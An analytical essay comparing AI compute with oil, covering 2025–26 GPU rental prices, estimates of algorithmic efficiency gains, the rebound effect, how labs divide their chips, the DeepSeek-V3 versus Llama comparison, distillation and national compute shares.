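The price of renting an H100 fell steeply for most of the chip's first three years. Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, and by the end of that year smaller providers were charging as little as $1.49 an hour, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis recorded a low of $1.70 an hour for one-year contracts in October 2025. Most people in the market expected prices to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers, because they supply computing much more cheaply.

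By March 2026, the one-year rent had risen to $2.35. AI agents and image and video generators had greatly increased demand for computing. Memory had also become so expensive that server prices jumped, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rent agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. The firm sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in this market, but other measures moved the same way. On 7 September, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn's index, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were turning back to the H100.

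In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures cover different providers and types of contract, so the gap between them doesn't show a change in price. But both are far above the low of a year earlier, and an H100 almost certainly cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than in autumn 2025.

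Older chips were still becoming obsolete. In November 2025, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for only 28 cents an hour more than the older H200, and by mid-2026 the gap had grown to $1.80. The investor Tunguz reads this as a sign that the older chips are depreciating, and they are, compared with newer chips. But the shortage of Blackwell chips raised their rents, which also raised the most that renters would pay for older chips. In September, the H100 still rented for only half as much as the B200, but the B200's rent had risen.

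How fast AI chips lose value therefore depends on demand. If the rent in the worked example stays at $2.40 for three years and then falls by 30% a year, the chip is worth $26,300 at the start of its fourth year instead of $10,200. In that case, a six-year depreciation schedule, which puts the chip at $20,200, understates its value.

People who sign long contracts still seem to expect rents to fall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that data centres earned about $40 million per megawatt a year under contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million under five-year contracts. A rent that started at $40 million would average about $18.7 million, the top of that range, if it fell by 39% a year for five years. The 39% figure overstates the decline the market expects, because landlords also accept less in return for a guaranteed income, and they signed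 some of the long contracts when rents were lower. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain if both sides expect rents to stay where they are.

The shortage showed signs of easing in late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of computing power. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that had rented too much. According to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic was returning chips.

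However, the rental indexes didn't show a general fall. In the week to 28 November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Only the rent for the newer B300 fell, by 5.7% to $10.85, and SpaceX's cut brought its price to roughly that level. In early December, the B200 rented for $8.92 on Ornn's index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to 中财网. At such rents, a cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months, so even a chip that lasts only the two to three years Burry assumes could be a good investment.

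Rents are unlikely to stay so high. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices rose during the year while the prices of the AI tokens that GPUs produce fell. Companies that rent chips to sell tokens therefore have to produce more tokens from each chip to break even.

### How stored oil differs

Stored oil doesn't depreciate in this way. The United States has kept an emergency reserve in salt caverns on the Gulf coast since the 1970s. Crude remains usable there for decades, and no better kind comes out every two years to make it worth less. The owner does risk a fall in the oil price. Crude rose above $140 a barrel in mid-2008 and was below $40 by the end of that year. American oil futures briefly traded below zero in April 2020, and crude cost more than $120 two years later. But whenever the owner sells, a stored barrel fetches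 about as much as a newly pumped barrel of the same grade.

Rents in 2026 show that the price of computing can rise as well as fall, so chips are more like oil in this respect than critics of long accounting lives expected. But a shortage can keep raising the value of an old chip only if it keeps getting worse. If a chip's rent falls by 30% a year relative to that of the newest model, after ten years it earns less than 3% of what the newest model does. For the old chip to earn its original rent, the newest model would then have to rent for about 35 times what the newest model rents for today. Storing the chip unused would prevent wear but not this decline, which is a problem for any government that wants to hold chips in reserve.

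## How better algorithms change what a chip can do

A chip loses value when a faster one comes out, but it also becomes able to do more over time, because developers keep finding training methods and data that produce a better model from the same number of operations. An H100 therefore contributes more to a model trained in 2026 than to one trained in 2023, although it runs no faster. So the benefit of each operation isn't fixed the way the heat from a barrel of oil is.

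### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose it improves by a factor of a each year. If a model needs C(0) operations today, then after t years a developer can match it with:

C(t) = C(0) / a^t

If training a model takes 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of a = 3 each year, training an equivalent model would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would need 29 days for the original training run and about 26 hours for the equivalent run three years later.

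A developer can also keep the compute constant and train a better model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the measure that researchers use for this, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × a^t

With a = 3, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP three years from now would get the same results as one who uses 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. A country that neither bought nor lost any chips in those years would have 27 times as much effective compute, provided its developers learned the new methods.

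Engines improve too, so the distance a car can travel on a barrel of oil isn't fixed either. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Automotive Trends Report*, the average new American car or light truck went 13.1 miles on a gallon in model year 1975 and 27.1 miles in 2023. Mileage therefore doubled in 48 years, growing about 1.5% a year. At a = 3, the yield of a FLOP doubles in less than eight months. The mileage figures understate how much engines improved, because carmakers used part of the gain to make vehicles heavier and more powerful. But even if engines had improved three times as fast as those figures suggest, doubling would still have taken about 16 years. Engines also have a known limit, since none can deliver more energy than its fuel contains, whereas the limit for learning algorithms is unknown.

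### How researchers estimate the rate

Epoch AI describes two common ways to estimate a. Researchers can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and draw a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell. They can also write a formula that links compute, date and performance, and fit it to a large set of models. Both methods are limited by a lack of data, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon score too well on any given test for their results to show which is better.

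For years the standard figure came from the formula method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used 230 models from 2012 to 2023 to study pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The team found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The 95% confidence interval for that factor, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64.

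The formula assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one date, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), nevertheless put the rate at about 3.5, close to the original figure.

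Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem of tests that become too easy. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and placed all the models on one scale of capability, much as chess ratings allow comparison of players who never met. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

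a = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k, because if compute helps less, then under the formula more of the observed progress must come from methods and data. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

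None of these estimates captures post-training well. In this later stage, developers teach a model to answer questions, use tools and reason at length before replying. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, although they cost more to run. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time these models arrived. Ho's current best guess, including post-training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

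### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match a given level of performance falls once a leading developer has reached it. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. It plotted a trend line in the compute needed for each of about a dozen levels of performance. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell 57-fold.

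Developers behind the frontier have two advantages over those at it. They know that the goal is reachable, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model for about 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

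One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove Scher's result. The critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 reached their scores through sheer quantity of compute, so almost any careful developer who came later would seem to have made enormous progress. When Scher repeated the calculation without these models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim.

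The critic's broader complaint still has merit. Removing two models shifted the average by almost a quarter, and the rates for individual performance levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer developers may also train their models more closely to the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up, and their forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The median of 16-fold is a better guide than the headline figure of 60-fold.

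### Gains that appear only at scale

If training became ten times more efficient each year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how little the basic design of language models changed between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. This may be partly because some advances help developers more when they use more compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute old and new kinds of model need by training both. The old kind was the LSTM, which reads text one word after another. The new kind was the transformer, a 2017 design that processes a whole passage at once and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two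 trends to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

The benefit of a second advance also grew with scale. In 2022 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this made little difference to small models, but it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of training in 2023. The two advances account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total to the transformer, but warned that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

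Most other advances give about the same small gain at any model size, and few of them saved even half the compute in the experiments. On small models, the separate gains, including the one from the switch from the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because several of them fix the same problem.

A developer's size affects how much it has gained from a decade of algorithmic research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, when training budgets grew over that period. For a developer whose budget stayed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

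Their result also changes what the yearly rate means. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards would still have increased their lead over the LSTM every year by training larger models. Measuring against the LSTM makes this look like steady invention, even though the algorithm is no better than the previous year's transformer. If compute stopped growing, this part of the gain would stop too.

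The evidence for scale-dependence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Leading models have hundreds of billions or more, and Ho describes the extrapolation as heroic. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, reports a similar pattern, but its evidence comes from a model of 165 million parameters and a review of earlier papers. Three methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 times, while the earlier papers suggested a gain of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale.

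There is also evidence that progress doesn't always need bigger training budgets. Ho notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of AI's recent improvement to better algorithms.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the problem has little effect on companies' own estimates, because companies probably compare their new methods with last year's. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it. The gain is about 3.3×. If the company had kept its compute at last year's 10^25 FLOP, the gain might have been 2.5×. Davidson invented these numbers to illustrate the argument, and only the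 companies have the data to test it.

### How much comes from better data

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for what researchers measure. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the improvement not explained by added compute comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more, and have models generate examples of the skills they want.

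Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

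That is well below the threefold rate, and Patel and Han give several reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from advances that need scale, and they tested the models only on fairly easy questions and without post-training. Data quality may matter less for big models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Most of the datasets they tested are also selections from the same collection of web pages, so better filtering is, in their words, "clearly consumption of a finite stock". In this one respect AI progress resembles oil, although developers hope to get around the limit by training on text written by models.

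The cost of matching GPT-2 shows how the different sources of progress combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 to better data. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or a factor of a little under 2 per year.

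The essay's author, who has never trained a language model, thinks that the core methods have improved less than tenfold since the transformer and suspects that companies count some gains twice. For instance, if a bigger cluster lowers utilisation and engineers then restore it, a company may count both the added chips and an improvement in algorithms. But matching GPT-2 cheaply is weak evidence about gains at the frontier, because GPT-2 is small by today's standards.

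### What the range means

The last column of this table shows how long it would be until eight H100s (one server) could do in a month the training that takes 10,000 H100s a month today. It is calculated as t = ln(10,000 / 8) / ln(a), which assumes that the same rate continues and applies at every size.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Factor per year (a) | Years until one server is enough |
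|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–25 | 1.57 | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main methods at growing budgets, 2012–23 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–23 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models | 6 | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, with post-training | 10 | 3.1 |
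| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–25 | 16–60 | 2.6–1.7 |

Catching up is the relevant measure for someone with a single server. But the data behind the fastest rates cover barely two years, and nobody has shown that such rates can last. Estimates that rely on large training budgets fit this case badly, because the owner of one server wouldn't get the full gain. A government would need different policies for a two-year window than for a ten-year one, and the evidence doesn't rule out either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60. Even the slowest rate in the table is far faster than the rate at which cars have improved.

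### Inventing a method takes fewer chips than using it

If better algorithms can substitute for chips, it matters how many chips researchers need to find those algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), also from MIRI, catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one from the original papers. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight Nvidia chips from the 2016 generation. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours.

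Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could still have made under two strict hypothetical caps. One limited them to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and the other to eight H100s. About half of the 36 would have remained possible under either cap. A quarter of them needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to calculate an identical result and their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model.

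The catalogue probably understates how much compute research takes, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers under a real cap would use compute more sparingly, so they might manage more than half of the innovations. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap of the same size would then restrict research much more.

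Barnett's finding is compatible with the evidence that large developers gain most from better algorithms. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but only developers with thousands of chips could get most of its benefit.

Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas matter more at large scale. Josephson cites multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. It did little for the small models of the time but became important once models grew.

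### Does research need more compute every year?

AI companies use large amounts of compute for experiments as well as for training finished models. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which experiments are the only thing that produces better algorithms. Its long-run result is:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experiment compute

A large λ means that extra experiments speed up progress a lot, and a large β means that new ideas quickly become harder to find. If experiment compute starts to grow half as fast, algorithmic progress eventually slows by half. A shortage of chips would therefore slow AI progress first through smaller training runs and later also through fewer new methods.

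This conclusion follows from assuming that compute, rather than researchers, limits progress. The team did compare models from the Llama and Qwen families, and found that the length of the tasks a model can handle rises steadily with its training compute. That supports another part of their theory, but it doesn't show that experiments cause algorithmic progress. The team acknowledges that other theoretical models would predict the same pattern.

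Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. With compute fixed, a company that doubles its labour speeds up by 46%, and would need 3.5 times the labour to double its speed. A company that doubles only its compute speeds up by 37%.

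Tadepalli applied this reasoning to a report by the evaluation group METR, which had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli allowed for that, the share due to AI fell below half. Tadepalli assumed the exponents but says the main result doesn't depend on them.

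Compute, research staff and spending on data have all grown together, so past trends can't show how much each contributed to better algorithms. A company could test the effect of compute by giving similar teams different amounts and comparing their discoveries. For now, research compute probably matters a good deal, because people who train large models say it does and some advances appear only at scale. Barnett's catalogue suggests that a shortage is unlikely to stop progress.

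### The rebound effect

Defenders of the oil comparison have a good reply to this. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheaper and people found more uses for it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total consumption rises. If the paradox applies to AI, better algorithms increase demand for chips.

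Whether it applies depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of a, and the price of a given piece of AI work falls by the same factor. If a 1% fall in price leads buyers to want about ε% more work, then:

new demand for compute = old demand × a^(ε − 1)

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for each piece of work to a third (a = 3) and the price elasticity of demand for work is 1.5 (ε = 1.5), buyers want 5.2 times as much work, so demand for compute rises by 73%. With ε = 0.5, it falls by 42%. The paradox, in which better algorithms increase demand for compute, occurs only when ε is above 1.

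The record so far fits a value above 1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Efficiency and demand have also risen together for running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold of that coming from better algorithms. Yet H100 rents rose in 2026, and TSMC could not make chips fast enough. In a passage that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

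This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Investors put money into AI for other reasons too, and models that can do new kinds of work attract buyers who would not have wanted the old ones at any price. Demand could also become less responsive once customers have as much AI work as they can use. But several years of rapid improvement in algorithms have coincided with a chip shortage, which anyone who expects better algorithms to make chips unimportant has to explain.

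The rebound effect supports only part of the comparison with oil, because it explains how compute can stay scarce and valuable but doesn't keep the yield of a FLOP constant. Two developers who know the same methods both multiply their compute by the same a^t, so the one with five times the chips still has five times the effective compute, and may have an even larger lead if the methods work best at scale. But the performance from a fixed amount of compute rises. At a = 3, 10^25 FLOP achieves a year later what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, however expensive the chips have become.

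## Why more chips do not automatically mean stronger AI

A lorry driver who buys diesel can burn it the same day. Crude oil has to go through a refinery first, but refineries run around the clock and take any suitable grade. A company that buys 10,000 AI chips has much more to arrange, including electricity, cooling, fast links between the chips, and engineers who can run them as one machine. The engineers need good data and methods, and the company has to decide how many chips to use for research, training and serving users.

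### From delivery to a working cluster

Many chips that companies have bought are not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

Politics can delay chips for longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, November 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the chips in storage could have supplied about as much computing as Elon Musk's AI company was using at the end of 2025.

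Training also needs fast links between chips. In each step, every chip uses its own share of the examples to calculate how the model should change, and then the chips exchange and combine their results before starting the next step. Suppose the calculation takes 10 seconds and the exchange takes 2. With links a quarter as fast, the exchange takes 8 seconds and the step takes 18 instead of 12, so the same chips complete a third fewer steps a day. Ten thousand chips scattered across a hundred universities could answer users' questions well, but they would be very slow at training one large model.

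Chips also differ in computing power, so a count of them can be misleading. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), reporting Epoch AI's figures, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number but only about 10% by computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. China's largest data centres are also small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

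### What the engineers do with it

Two companies with identical clusters can produce very different models. Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which works out "how to turn compute into smarter models", as he puts it in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Part of the work is reducing uncertainty about a training run before the company pays for it. Few people have this experience, and companies compete hard for them. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very high pay to join Meta.

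Results for Anthropic and OpenAI models show how much capability depends on the training recipe. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, had a lower loss than the company's o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149.

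Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a second stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and that pre-training loss doesn't measure its effects. A developer who put every chip into pre-training would get a model that predicts text very well but is only a mediocre assistant.

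### Dividing the compute

Most of a large owner's chips do something other than train its best model:

chips training the best model = chips owned × share running × share given to the AI lab × share used for research and training × share of that used for final training runs

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and perhaps 4 million of them were running. Its lab, Google DeepMind, used about 40% of those, while the rest served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Suppose that half of DeepMind's share went to research and training, as at OpenAI that year, and a fifth of that half to final training runs. The last figure is a guess, though Epoch AI has found that experiments use more compute than final runs. Then:

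5,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 160,000

That is about 3% of what Google owns.

Serving users competes with research for chips. In spring 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic was metering use during peak weekday hours. A successful product brings in money for more chips, but until those chips arrive, serving its users leaves less compute for developing the next model.

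Final training runs can use a small share of a developer's compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the biggest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. But even a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy all of those chips for less than a month.

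### Large owners and leading models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers use, regardless of who owns the chips. The last column of the table is based on Epoch AI's remarks in May 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Among the top two in agentic coding |
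| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Behind the top two in agentic coding |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Among the top two in agentic coding |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Spending heavily to catch up |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Renting a data centre to Anthropic |

Meta is the clearest case of a company with many chips but weaker models. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using, and was still trying to catch up. It used roughly half of its chips to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic owned very little hardware and had almost certainly used much less compute than OpenAI. Yet AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* reports that when Stanford University compared the best American and Chinese models in 2026, the American model was Anthropic's.

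SpaceXAI had plenty of chips but found that renting some of them out was a better use than running its own models on them. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

The table is weaker evidence against the idea that compute matters than the ownership figures are. Meta's lab used somewhat less compute than Anthropic, so having fewer chips to work with may explain part of its weakness. All five labs used enormous amounts of compute, within a factor of three of each other.

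### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The best-known case of doing more with fewer chips is DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Josephson compares its final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links to comply with American export rules. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

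A standard approximation explains where the saving came from:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, so training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts that sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

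Llama therefore needed 11.5 times as many operations, almost the same as the ratio of chip-hours, so DeepSeek's chips did useful work at about the same average rate as Meta's, roughly a third of 10^15 FLOP per second. Nearly all of the reduction in chip-hours came from doing less arithmetic per token. DeepSeek's engineers still deserve credit for reaching that speed despite slower links between chips, partly by using less precise numbers, which take less time to calculate and move.

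On Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours come to 78 days. V3's would come to one week.

The comparison covers only the final runs. It leaves out experiments, failed runs, salaries and data collection, and DeepSeek said its cost estimate excluded earlier research. If research took four times as much compute as the final run, V3 would have used about 14 million chip-hours in all. Nobody outside the company knows the real multiple. Meta's total would also be much higher than 30.84 million chip-hours.

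Llama was also an easy model to beat on efficiency. Meta chose a simple design because it was less likely to go wrong in training, and the critic of MIRI's estimate cited Llama as an example of compute making up for poor efficiency. V3 came out five months later. If algorithms improve 3- to 10-fold a year, those five months account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and Meta's choices probably explain most of the remaining difference.

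A skilled team can use several times fewer chip-hours than a less efficient one. But DeepSeek still used about 2,000 chips for two months, and Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at large scale. A team with 20 chips would not have produced V3, even if it had read the same papers.

### Copying a finished model

Training produces a file of numbers. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. If someone steals a copy, the owner still has the model, which is not true of a stolen barrel of oil.

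Many developers give such files away. Chinese companies have, with some exceptions, published their leading models and details of how they work, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Anyone with a few chips can run and adapt these models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that, in October 2026, the best published model for cyber security tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best unpublished models had six to seven months earlier. A government that had never trained a model could therefore obtain fairly recent capability by downloading one. Models that companies keep secret can also leak or be stolen, so the security of a data centre matters as well as its size.

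Distillation requires only the model's outputs, not the file. Suppose a developer sends a strong model a million questions and collects answers of 2,000 tokens each. By the formula above, training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on those 2 billion tokens takes 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could do this in about 39 hours. V3's own training took more than 7,000 times as many operations.

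Distillation costs more than it seems, because the student must already be a capable model before it can learn much from the teacher's answers, and that earlier training costs money too. The teacher's owner can also try to detect the student's questions and cut off access. TIME suggests that distillation may explain part of Chinese models' competitiveness. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic urges the US government to disrupt it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want this, since it sells the kind of model that others want to imitate, but the method is well established.

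Running a copied model for many people still takes many chips. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter used, or 7.4 × 10^10 for V3. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, might produce 50 tokens a second. Chips often wait for data when they generate text, so take 10% utilisation:

agents per chip = (10^15 × 0.1) / (7.4 × 10^10 × 50) ≈ 27

A country with 1,000 H100s could run about 27,000 such agents at once, and one with a million H100s could run about 27 million, even if both had downloaded the same model file. Larger models and longer documents reduce these numbers, and better software raises them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

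### Could a country become an "AI oil state"?

A country that can't train leading models might still sell computing power to those who can. Leicht examined this possibility after the US government announced a deal in May 2025 under which G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, would buy and run many Nvidia chips.

A major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5% of world production. Leicht estimated that the UAE might have 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, perhaps 5–10% of world supply, and called this the best case. Even with money, energy and a government that can build quickly, the UAE would barely match a major OPEC member. The EU's planned AI gigafactories and France's projects together might reach 2% of world supply.

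Even that estimate for the UAE now looks too high. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If it tripled again in 2026, 2 million would be just over 3% of the total.

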